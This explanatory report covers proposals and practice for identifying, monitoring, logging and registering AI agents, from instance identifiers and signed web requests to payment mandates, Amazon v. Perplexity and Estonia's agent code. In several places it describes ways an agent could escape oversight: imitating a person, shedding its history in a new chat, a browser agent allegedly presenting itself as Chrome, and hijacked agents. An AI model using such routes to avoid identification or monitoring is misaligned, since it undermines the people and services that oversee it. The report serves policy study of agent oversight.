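The simplest identifier would show only that an AI agent had taken part in a transaction. A more informative one would identify the particular agent and link to an "agent card", which might list its user and developers, its goal, the tools it can use, and any other agent that created it. Designers would also have to choose which actions require an identifier and who can see it. For example, they might require one for purchases but not for web searches, and show it to the bank but not the seller.

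In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. It doesn't have to store any records. It works best for clear rules, such as a limit on the tools an agent may use. The operator could also pause an unusually large payment until the user confirmed it, as banks do when they suspect fraud.

More ambitious monitoring would compare many agents at once. One agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, but many doing the same could cause a crash, and prices that move together might be a sign of collusion. However, each operator sees only its own agents, so it would miss a pattern spread across several operators, much as American regulators used to miss schemes spread across several brokers.

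Activity logs record what an agent did so that investigators can examine it later. The lightest logs contain only summaries or samples, and the fullest contain everything, which a regulator might require in a high-risk setting. The operator's log helps explain why the agent acted, while the log of the website or other service it used may contain more information about the effects.

Some effects would take years to appear. If many companies used agents to hire staff, for example, a bias might be visible only across all of them. The logs would therefore have to outlast the agents. This conflicts with operators' promises to business customers, some of whom pay for services that keep no logs. When Chan was writing, Google's version of such a service deleted logs after 72 hours, while the exchanges keep most CAT data for years.

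The more an agent does for someone, the more its logs reveal about that person's life. Governments or operators could abuse these records, and watching agents may be easier than watching people because a few companies hold all the data. Chan proposes collecting more data only where the risk is greater. The precedent is the CFTC's large-trader reporting system, which, like the SEC's, identifies only traders above a threshold. For lower-risk users, officials might see only statistics or records without names. They could obtain a name by showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator.

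### Agents that people run themselves

A user can download a model and run an agent at home or on rented cloud computers, or build one from several companies' systems. In either case, no single operator can tag, monitor and log what the agent does.

Identifiers would be the easiest measure to apply to agents that people run themselves, because an honest user could attach one with free software. The model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Monitoring and logging would be harder. A cloud company might notice a customer running a huge number of agents and could ask for proof that they were being monitored, but it would overlook a single agent and never see one on a laptop. A website's operator would see only what the agent did on that site.

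Banks and other services could require agents to have identifiers, but an agent could get around this by using the ordinary website and imitating a person. Chan suggests requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions, though a capable agent might forge or steal the documents.

These remedies would also give some companies more power. A few firms dominate cloud computing, so if they monitored their customers, they would be monitoring much of society. If banks and websites accepted agents only from certified operators, people would have to use those operators even if they kept excessive logs or had no agent that worked well in the user's language. Chan and his co-authors therefore do not recommend immediate adoption. They prefer to begin with voluntary standards, or to apply the remedies first to a few dangerous activities such as work on pathogens. A court could also treat users more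 leniently if they had followed the standards.

### What an agent identifier identifies

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session with it. The same model can behave very differently in two sessions, because the users gave it different instructions or an attacker hijacked one session, so an identifier for the model is not specific enough. Nor is an identifier for the user, who may have several agents. The paper compares the instance identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

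The identifier would have two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The paper suggests how an operator could handle changes:

| What happens | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| A user starts a new chat | Issues a new instance identifier |
| A user reopens a saved chat | Keeps the old identifier |
| A user asks for a second answer and continues from both | Gives each branch its own identifier, linked to the original |
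| A user combines several instances into one | Issues a new identifier, linked to those of the parts |
| A user retrains the model on extra data | Issues a new system identifier, linked to the old one |

This is more precise than the European rules on algorithm codes, but it would produce far more identifiers, most of them for chats that nobody will investigate. Users could also easily break the links and shed an agent's history by pasting the old conversation into a new chat. To detect that, the operator would have to compare the user's inputs across chats, which the paper proposes only for high-stakes uses.

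The links matter most when agents create other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a swindler's agent creates many sub-agents through different operators, and each sub-agent makes scam calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's identifier with the call. Once victims complain, the police can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. FINRA CAT links an order's records across brokers in a similar way. The paper says the police might also find the user through internet addresses, so identifiers might only save time in this case. The swindler could also choose operators that issue no identifiers, unless phone companies refused to connect agents without them.

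Identifiers would need protection against attackers who alter them on the way to the recipient, invent them in a respectable operator's name, or attach genuine ones to different agents. Encryption, digital signatures and methods that bind an identifier to a particular output can deal with these attacks. But a signature proves who supplied the information, not that it is true. The paper notes that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's safety.

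Developers often publish little that could go on an agent card. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. Most developers disclosed little about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

### Reasons to carry an identifier

Users gain little from making their own agents traceable, so others have to pressure them to do it. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that governments could require identifiers for large financial transactions. Websites could limit requests from visitors without identifiers, which would slow agents down but barely affect people. Other people's software could block unidentified agents, much as browsers warn against websites without a valid security certificate.

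Browsers, search engines and campaigners made those certificates normal without any central authority to enforce them. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because a website's owner gives up hardly any privacy by having a certificate, whereas an agent's user might give up some anonymity with every purchase.

Another reason to expect cooperation in 2024 was that agents were bad at using ordinary web pages and worked better through interfaces made for software, where a service could require an identifier. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warned in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents might soon learn to use human interfaces, which might leave little time to establish separate ones. Agents such as Dots can now log in as their users, so a service can no longer assume that agents need a separate interface.

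### Linking an agent to a person and a permission

An instance identifier does not have to reveal who is responsible for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a separate step, identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could hold the name in confidence and release it for good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

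AI Frontiers, a newsletter, describes a version that workshop participants designed. An agent would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. Businesses dealing with the agent would learn little from the identifier, but they could ask the registry to trace the responsible person. The CAT's customer codes work in much the same way, with the broker in the registry's place. A registry for agents would have to decide whose requests to answer, which is harder when any business might ask than when only a few regulators can.

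It is also unclear which actions to link to an agent, since an agent using a website produces clicks rather than complete messages like share orders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes linking single clicks to an agent as probably infeasible and leaves open whether linking groups of actions would be better.

Even if a business knows both the person and the agent, it may not know whether the person allowed the action. South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose three credentials to solve this. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third is a mandate, meaning a machine-readable record of what a principal (here the user) has allowed an agent to do, within what limits and until when.

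With a mandate, the airline in the earlier example could have seen the customer's €200 limit and refused to sell her agent a €300 ticket. She could also have withdrawn the agent's permission without changing her own login. The European algorithm codes do not show whether a client agreed to a program's decision.

### Channels, certificates and reversals

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes measures well beyond identification, including a separate channel for agents that a website could close in an emergency while still serving people. India's kill switch for trading algorithms is more precise, but it requires every order to be tagged.

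Independent auditors could certify an agent's properties, such as whether it deletes sensitive data after use. The paper cites a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. A 2009 study found that the websites TRUSTe had certified were less trustworthy than those it had not, presumably because the least trustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

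Businesses that deal with agents could also report incidents to a central body. If an agent runs on private hardware, these reports might be the only source of information about it, because no operator or cloud company monitors it. But if the agent was anonymous, a report might contain little that anyone could investigate.

Some mistakes could be reversed, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. Users might then supervise their agents less carefully, so the paper suggests making them pay an insurance premium or part of the loss.

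A company that can undo its agents' mistakes benefits immediately, even if no other company can. But an agent identifier is useless until other people's systems recognise it. Financial regulators avoided this problem by making identification compulsory.

### Registration on the model of company law

Technical standards do not determine who is liable for an agent. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that law has to create the institutions that make and apply rules, as well as the rules themselves, and includes registration of autonomous agents among those institutions. Markets already have such institutions for people and companies, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that they are easy to take for granted.

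*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from the law and economics of acting on someone else's behalf. Human agents often know more than the people they act for, have some discretion and may not be loyal. AI agents raise the same problems. Suppose a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, and whether it may delegate part of the job to another agent.

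Principals usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of legal action. Kolt doubts these will work as well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and operates at a speed and scale no human could match. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for them.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-level registry that draws on company registration and securities identifiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration creates a new kind of legal object with defined attributes and offers legal protections in return. Full registration also requires someone to post a bond and accept a procedure for resolving disputes. Werbach hopes the resulting information would let insurers cover agents, so that the system could sustain itself without a government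 mandate.

The main incentive is limited liability, which courts could remove in cases of abuse. Trading regulators have offered nothing like it. Limited liability might attract cautious businesses but would do little to attract swindlers, who do not expect to pay damages anyway. At the standard level, which requires no bond, it could also leave victims with losses that the agent's owner would otherwise have had to cover.

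Werbach would keep the registry on a blockchain, a shared database whose entries are hard to alter. Someone would still have to check that each entry was true when the owner made it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter approach called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would register each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. Each system would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check every action against those terms and the relevant law at the moment the system acted. Those responsible for the system could also revoke its authority.

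Their main criticism is that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission, but not who is legally responsible or whether the permission was valid. For example, a credential may prove that someone in a purchasing department authorised an agent to sign a contract, but not that this employee had the power to commit the company.

The proposals differ most on how much should be compulsory. OpenAI would leave identification optional in many settings, and Werbach relies on inducements. Blycha and colleagues discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. Their version would give an authority the most complete picture of the agents in use, but would do the most to exclude people who run their own. They acknowledge that the framework is limited by participants outside it,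 and that they have not yet tested the system in practice.

### Whether an agent needs a legal status of its own

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes going beyond registration by creating "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents could do business. A bank could check an agent's credentials against a public registry and trace who owned the entity. The article also proposes tying every action of an AI to a human principal, which it calls "thin" identification. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same writers, notes that the corporation, with its registered name and its own assets, was a legal response to sprawling businesses with no obvious person to sue. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) urges Delaware to lead in giving autonomous systems a legal form.

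Shruti Rajagopalan disagrees in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that the law has treated corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and making it a legal person would not provide one.

Rajagopalan's argument is the stronger one for oversight. An entity with its own assets could make it easier to compensate victims, but an investigator needs a person who can explain what the agent was doing and stop it. No regulator that keeps a register for algorithmic trading has had to make a program a legal person to hold somebody responsible for it.

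## How AI agents identify themselves in practice

While researchers designed registries, companies built their own systems. Since 2025, agents have been able to sign their visits to websites, present a customer's permission at checkout and hold accounts in an employer's computer systems. Most of these systems give information to the business on the other side of a transaction, not to a public authority.

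### Signing requests to websites

Programs that visit websites already had ways to identify themselves. They normally send a line of text called the User-Agent, which names the program, and some operators publish the internet addresses their programs use. But anyone can copy another program's User-Agent, and a cloud company may rent the same address to several customers in turn. An operator could agree on a password with individual websites, but not with every site its agents might visit.

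Web Bot Auth replaces these with a digital signature. Meunier (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, announced the first two drafts in May 2025. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

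Suppose a company runs a travel agent that visits an airline's website:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request. These include the airline's domain name, the address of the key directory, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
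4. The software adds three lines to the request, containing the signature, a list of what it covers and the directory's address.
5. The airline, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later visits.

The check fails if someone has altered a signed part of the request. If the check succeeds, the airline still has to decide whether to let the agent in, limit how many pages it can request, or turn it away.

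### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that web address signed the request, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a customer authorised the purchase. Anyone with a website can publish a key, and an operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and start again at another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

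The airline is therefore in roughly the same position as American regulators in 2010, who could identify the broker but not the client. The airline may know the customer's name from her account, but the signature does not connect her to the agent or show what she allowed it to do. The draft advises against keys that identify individual people, because websites could use such keys to track them. It also recommends separate keys for agents that an operator wants sites to tell apart, but does not require a different key for each user's agent or each version of the software.

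Someone who steals a signed request can also reuse its signature. The minimum signature covers the site's domain but not the page or the contents of a form, so the thief could change an order for one ticket to five without invalidating the signature. Encrypted connections make such theft difficult, and the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Operators can sign more of the request, but the draft does not require this. Most automated visitors only read pages, and signing the contents of every form would slow down large uploads.

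A stolen key is harder to deal with because it can't be revoked everywhere at once. The operator can remove it from the directory, but websites may continue to accept it until they refresh their stored copies, which may take a day in the draft's example. A site could block the operator's address sooner, but that would also shut out the operator's legitimate agents.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a related proposal by engineers from Cloudflare and Amazon, would add a file listing an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. China's program traders must also report their highest expected order rate, but a broker checks their reports, whereas an agent's operator would publish its own description.

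### How the payment companies identify agents

An online shop has more reason to check who is buying than who is reading its pages, and card networks can set conditions for using their cards. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, but Visa approves the agents and provides the directory of their keys. The signed message indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying, and includes a number that the merchant should accept only once, to prevent the message from being reused. The agent can also send payment details and information that helps the merchant recognise a returning customer.

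Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and replaces the customer's card number with a token, a substitute number linked to the agent and to the customer's permission. The token works only for that agent and within that permission, so a stolen token is less useful than a stolen card number. The bank that issued the card can also see that an agent was involved.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, is designed mainly to prove what the customer wanted. Its original version has three signed mandates. An intent mandate records what the customer asked for and the limits she set. A cart mandate records the exact goods and price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. These mandates resemble those South and colleagues had proposed earlier that year.

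AP2 was slower to reach shops than its publicity suggested. In early 2026, *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in AI agents' payments, still classed it as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation.

### One purchase and the records it leaves

Suppose a customer in Lyon asks an agent to buy a flight to Lisbon on Friday if the price falls below €200. She signs an intent mandate, and at 3 a.m., while she is asleep, the agent finds a seat for €184. Suppose also that the airline, the card network, the bank and the agent's operator all support AP2 and one of the card networks' schemes.

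The agent signs its request to the airline and presents the mandate. The airline checks that the flight and price are within the customer's limits, then signs an offer. The agent sends the card token and a payment mandate, which records that the customer was absent. Her bank approves the payment, and the airline issues the ticket.

| Who | Main records | What is normally missing |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Passenger, flight, price, her signed limits, the agent's signature | Other flights the agent considered |
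| Card network | Token, airline, amount, a flag for the agent and for her absence | The conversation with the agent |
| Bank | Her account, airline, amount, the same flags | The conversation with the agent |
| Agent's operator | Her instructions, the pages visited, the agent's steps | The bank's reasons for approving the payment |

The mandate would settle a dispute over the price. It would help less if she had asked for "a cheap flight to Lisbon soon" and disliked the departure time. Her signature also doesn't prove that the agent chose well, since a hijacked agent could buy the worst available flight for €199 and stay within the mandate.

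The payment flag is the closest thing here to a tag on a share order. It passes through companies that can refuse the payment, and a payment network could use it to count agents' purchases across many shops. But no public authority automatically receives a copy, whereas European regulators do receive transaction reports automatically. The flag would probably be missing if the agent had used her stored card on the airline's ordinary website.

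Other protocols avoid the card networks. Under x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, a seller's computer answers an agent's request with a price and payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request. The buyer needs no account with the seller, so the seller may learn little about the buyer beyond the digital wallet that paid. The payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo developed a similar system, the Machine Payments Protocol, which adds receipts and running tabs. Mao and colleagues considered it the most mature of the agent payment protocols they examined.

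### Directories and workplace accounts

A signature is more useful if the recipient can look up the agent behind it. The Agent Name Service, proposed in 2025, would allow this through a directory modelled on the internet's domain name system. An agent's name can include its provider, function and version number, and a digital certificate links the name to a key. The version number addresses a problem with Europe's algorithm codes, but the provider would still have to decide which changes require a new one.

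ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for three registries of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. One lists agents, another holds feedback from those who have dealt with them, and a third records checks of their work. Anyone can read the entries, but an agent's registered owner may be identified only by a blockchain address, which isn't enough for an investigator to know whom to question. The standard was still a draft with limited use in early 2026.

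Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities in the system an employer uses to manage staff accounts, so administrators can restrict what each agent may open and review its activity. Each agent has a human sponsor who is responsible for it. An investigator who works for the company or can compel it to cooperate can use this information to answer most of their questions. A website that the agent visits does not automatically see the sponsor's name.

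Before such accounts existed, companies often had to improvise. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. They completed about four in five cases the same day, while staff had needed several days. But the agents used general-purpose accounts with far more access than their tasks required, and reviewers could find no job that justified the extra access. Nobody could match the logs of the agents' actions to the applicants' cases.

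One agent might fetch a policy, another interpret it and a third combine the results, so a log of the final decision did not show where a mistake had occurred. Guda and colleagues found that they had to record the messages between agents and attach the same case number to every step. The SEC originally wanted a single identifier for each share order for much the same reason. A company can impose such an identifier on its own systems more easily than a regulator can impose one on thousands of brokers.

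### Delegation and traceability at the IETF

The same problem is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Web Bot Auth lets several parties sign one request. The extra signatures can show that an intermediary handled the request, but they do not prove that one party authorised another. The Web Bot Auth draft leaves delegation to other standards.

IETF participants discussed some of these at their meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. One session, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore possible new work. The existing OAuth and WIMSE groups also held a joint session. The OAuth group maintains the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. The WIMSE group works on identities for software that runs across several systems.

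In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Heather Flanagan (2026) reports that the joint session discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 for identifying the running copy. Even with the running copy identified, when an agent creates a sub-agent, a website may not be able to determine whether the sub-agent's permission came from the user.

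Her larger concern is privacy. An airline has always been able to see that someone looked at flights. A detailed record of delegation might also reveal that she needed a seat suited to a medical condition, and that she had a job interview at her destination and did not want her employer to find out. The airline needs to know about the seat but not the interview. If every service received the same identifier for her, the services could also combine their records.

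Flanagan points out that a service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who gave that permission. This would protect the user's privacy in ordinary dealings. The agent's operator could keep the user's name on record for investigators, as brokers do for the CAT, but operators are not required to join the IETF's schemes.

### How many agents declare themselves

There appears to be no reliable estimate of what share of agents are undeclared. Counting signed requests would give the number of visits by declared agents, but the rest of a site's traffic is a mixture of people, older bots and undeclared agents. Meunier and Major warn that an unsigned request is not evidence of anything, including an attempt to hide.

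The available adoption figures do not count autonomous agents. Loosemore cites a 4,700% rise in visits to US shops from generative AI services in the year to July 2025, but the starting point was tiny, and most of the visitors were people who had followed a link from a chatbot. They were also less likely to buy something than other visitors. In a Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them, but the people who objected had chosen to use the service.

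Company figures, such as Meta's count of Muse accounts, show how many people have an agent but not how it identifies itself. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself when it browses, so at least one widely used agent seems to be undeclared at one of the largest online shops.

Researchers could estimate a range for the number of agent visits, as ESMA did for high-frequency trading before orders carried tags. They could count signed visits for the lower bound and use suspicious behaviour to estimate the rest. The upper figure would be less reliable than ESMA's, because an agent that has to interpret each page before it clicks may be no faster than a person.

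### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important legal dispute over undeclared agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its optional Assistant can shop for the user. It sends screenshots of what the user sees to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The browser on the user's computer then communicates with the shop.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon alleged that Comet instead presented itself as Google Chrome (JD Supra, *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California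 law.

Amazon argued that customers could not give Perplexity permission to enter a store whose owner had refused it. It also said that Comet did not disclose when it was shopping and sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that its users, not the company, had accessed Amazon. In its appeal, it argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal law to block competing software that their customers had chosen, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026).

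On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had (summarised in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order on March 17, before it took effect.

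On August 4, the appeals court cancelled it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person". Since the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, had contacted Amazon, it was the user who had gained access. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

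The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its contracts with customers. It found only that Amazon was unlikely to win with this particular law, and did not decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself.

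The reasoning in this ruling might lead a cautious company to choose an agent design that is harder to identify. An agent that runs on its operator's servers can sign its requests fairly easily, but those servers contact the shop directly, so the operator may have less protection under the ruling. An agent in the user's own browser is harder to distinguish from the user, and its operator now has the stronger defence.

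On August 18, Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' power to set terms for potentially destructive agents. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, complaining that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is answerable for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had backed the narrower reading of the law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's request on September 10.

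Amazon and Perplexity both have a reasonable point. A shop can't set sensible limits for agents that pretend to be people, and agents' mistakes may cost it money. But Amazon wanted to recognise the Assistant so that it could exclude it, and Perplexity had little reason to volunteer an identifier that would make its product useless in the store. Amazon also had a commercial interest in keeping shoppers on pages where it shows them advertisements. A duty to identify agents would be easier to accept with some limit on shops refusing them, though that would mean telling private shops whom they must serve.

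Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message stating that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use they had accepted.

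Amazon said Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also argued that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Amazon had evidently found a way to detect Muse without a declaration, but a small shop may not be able to. Relying on a contract also has a drawback for Amazon, because the people who agreed to its conditions, and might be liable for breaking them, are its own customers.

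## Government registries and disclosure rules for AI agents

The Ninth Circuit left open whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. Governments have begun working on the question, mostly for reasons unrelated to shopping. Estonia's cabinet has approved a bill that would give people an official code for their agents. A US senator has drafted a bill to register the companies that run agents, and China has published a national standard that includes identity codes. The European Union and California already require some machines to disclose that they are machines, but those laws predate the widespread use of agents.

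### Estonia's plan

On June 17, 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed an advisory board's proposal to create digital identities for AI agents. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an agent would act for a person, company or other organisation with limited powers, such as permission only to view data or to draw up payments up to a set amount. Currently, people who want an assistant to do one task may have to let it do everything they can do themselves.

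In *Built for Delegation*, Luukas Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, describes Estonia's plan as a modest extension of a system that Estonians already use to act for one another. He rejects some newspapers' reports that Estonia was about to give bots legal rights. The essay gives his personal views, not government policy, but it contains the clearest account of how the code might work.

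Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code. State registries, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it, which makes it easy to match a person's records across computer systems. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. To log in or sign a document, its holder also needs an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, and a PIN.

The same codes let Estonians give each other mandates, each of which links the giver's code to the recipient's. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as herself, and the tax office's system checks what the company has allowed her to do. Ilves counted more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone.

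A program has no personal code, so it cannot receive a mandate. If it files a tax return with its user's login, the tax office sees only the user. Ilves describes an agent code that would give the program its own identifier. The code would have the same format as a personal code but probably begin with a 9, and a separate register would link it to the program's owner.

Suppose a woman called Mari has an accountant but wants a program to prepare her tax return this year. Her mandates might look like this, with invented and shortened codes:

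| Who grants it | Who receives it | What it allows | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mari (4…21) | Her accountant (4…86) | Prepare and submit tax returns | December 2027 |
| Mari (4…21) | Mari's agent code (9…07) | View tax data and prepare returns | June 2027 |

The tax office could let the program fill in the form but not submit it. The office's records would also show which entries the program made and which Mari made herself.

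### One code for many programs

The agent code would give a person one machine identity, separate from her own, to entrust to whatever software she was using, rather than identify a particular program. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, another former government technology chief, who argues that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on the same day, so registering each one would be hopeless. If Mari switched to another company's assistant, she could keep both the code and the mandates attached to it.

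In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed almost the opposite of Estonia's approach, with a new identifier for roughly every chat session. Estonia's approach needs far less upkeep. It also avoids the problem, which Indian exchanges face with trading algorithms, of deciding when a changed program has become a new one.

The disadvantage is that officials can learn little from the code about what went wrong. If one of Mari's programs withdrew her building permit application by mistake, officials could trace the withdrawal to Mari, but she might not know which program had done it. If a faulty update made ten thousand people's assistants file the wrong form on the same night, officials would see ten thousand unrelated codes and would have to ask the owners what software they used, much as a European supervisor has to ask trading firms. A public service could also require the program's name and version.

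### The narrower draft and its critics

By October there was a draft bill, and those consulted had 12 days to comment. Practitioners, public agencies and lawyers criticised it, while the minister responsible wanted to speed it up, according to the business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti.

The government had planned to let individuals and companies each register several agents. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, describes a narrower version in which only individuals can register at first, with one agent each. The government will see how that works before going further. Under Ilves's design, one registration could still serve any number of programs. But the change leaves out companies, whose routine reports and declarations were among the obvious uses for the code.

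The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. It sent 11 pages of comments, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous, and recommended that ministries not approve it as written.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, said that registering an agent would not be enough to make it secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person with an ID card. Otherwise, he said, agents given broad powers could lower the security of the whole system.

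The objection is serious. If agent codes are as public as personal codes, anyone can copy one, so the protection has to come from the keys that go with it. Mari keeps her card in her purse and types the PIN herself, but a program that works while she is asleep needs keys it can use without her. A thief who found those keys could do whatever her mandates allowed.

Estonia's data protection regulator questioned what a register entry could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. An entry could show that Mari had a code for her agents. To find out whether she had allowed a particular action, an official would need the mandate and a reliable record that the program had used the code.

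Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give AI agents identities of their own. She had argued that the state needed to regulate agents because people already let them search for flights and buy tickets, sometimes with the user's credit card details.

This addresses the fear that Estonia was creating a new kind of legal person, but not Ansper's objection. Mari can use the code to show that an action was a program's and not her own only if nobody else could have used the code. It also would not make her card details safer on an airline's website, since the airline might never ask for it.

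Only the State Chancellery, and no ministry, had approved the draft by the deadline for comments. The cabinet approved the bill anyway on November 12. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that it would amend the Public Information Act. According to Delovye Vedomosti, supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt. The bill still needed a majority in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, which appears not to have voted on it by early December.

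### What Estonian public services would have to check

Even a well-protected code is useless if the tax office's computers cannot interpret it. A separate project at the Estonian Information System Authority is addressing this problem, with a budget of €1 million, from May 2026 to April 2028. The authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* explains that the project will work out how a public service can check whom an agent represents and what it may do. It will consider how far existing tools can help, including Pääsuke, which connected services use to check who may represent whom.

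The project separates reading information, taking an action, and approving or signing, which a login tends to combine. An agent with permission to look up Mari's old building permits could not use that permission to apply for a new one. If she let the agent apply, she might still have to sign the application herself.

The project will test one service before it ends, so if parliament passes the bill soon, people could have agent codes well before most public services are ready for them.

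Kratt Nation, a paper by an Estonian working group, argues that the systems receiving an agent's actions should enforce the limits on it. An attacker who hijacks a user's agent might make it ignore its instructions, but cannot make the tax office accept a form that the user's mandate doesn't cover. Loosemore gives businesses similar advice. This approach works especially well for a state that runs many of the receiving systems itself.

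### Senator Warner's offer of access for registration

The American proposal instead aims to stop large platforms from shutting out agents that compete with their own. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would give users a right to choose an agent to shop, post or change account settings for them on any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platform would have to provide an interface for such agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law.

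That would change the incentives in disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity, because a registered agent could identify itself and still get access.

Warner released the text as a discussion draft, with the bill number and committee left blank and one deadline still in brackets. The draft has not become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and even a formally introduced bill would have to start again if it were not enacted by then.

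The draft calls the software a "custodial user agent". The agent must have the user's express authorisation, act within a documented scope and stop when the user withdraws permission. The company that offers the agent, called the provider, must register before the agent uses a platform's interface.

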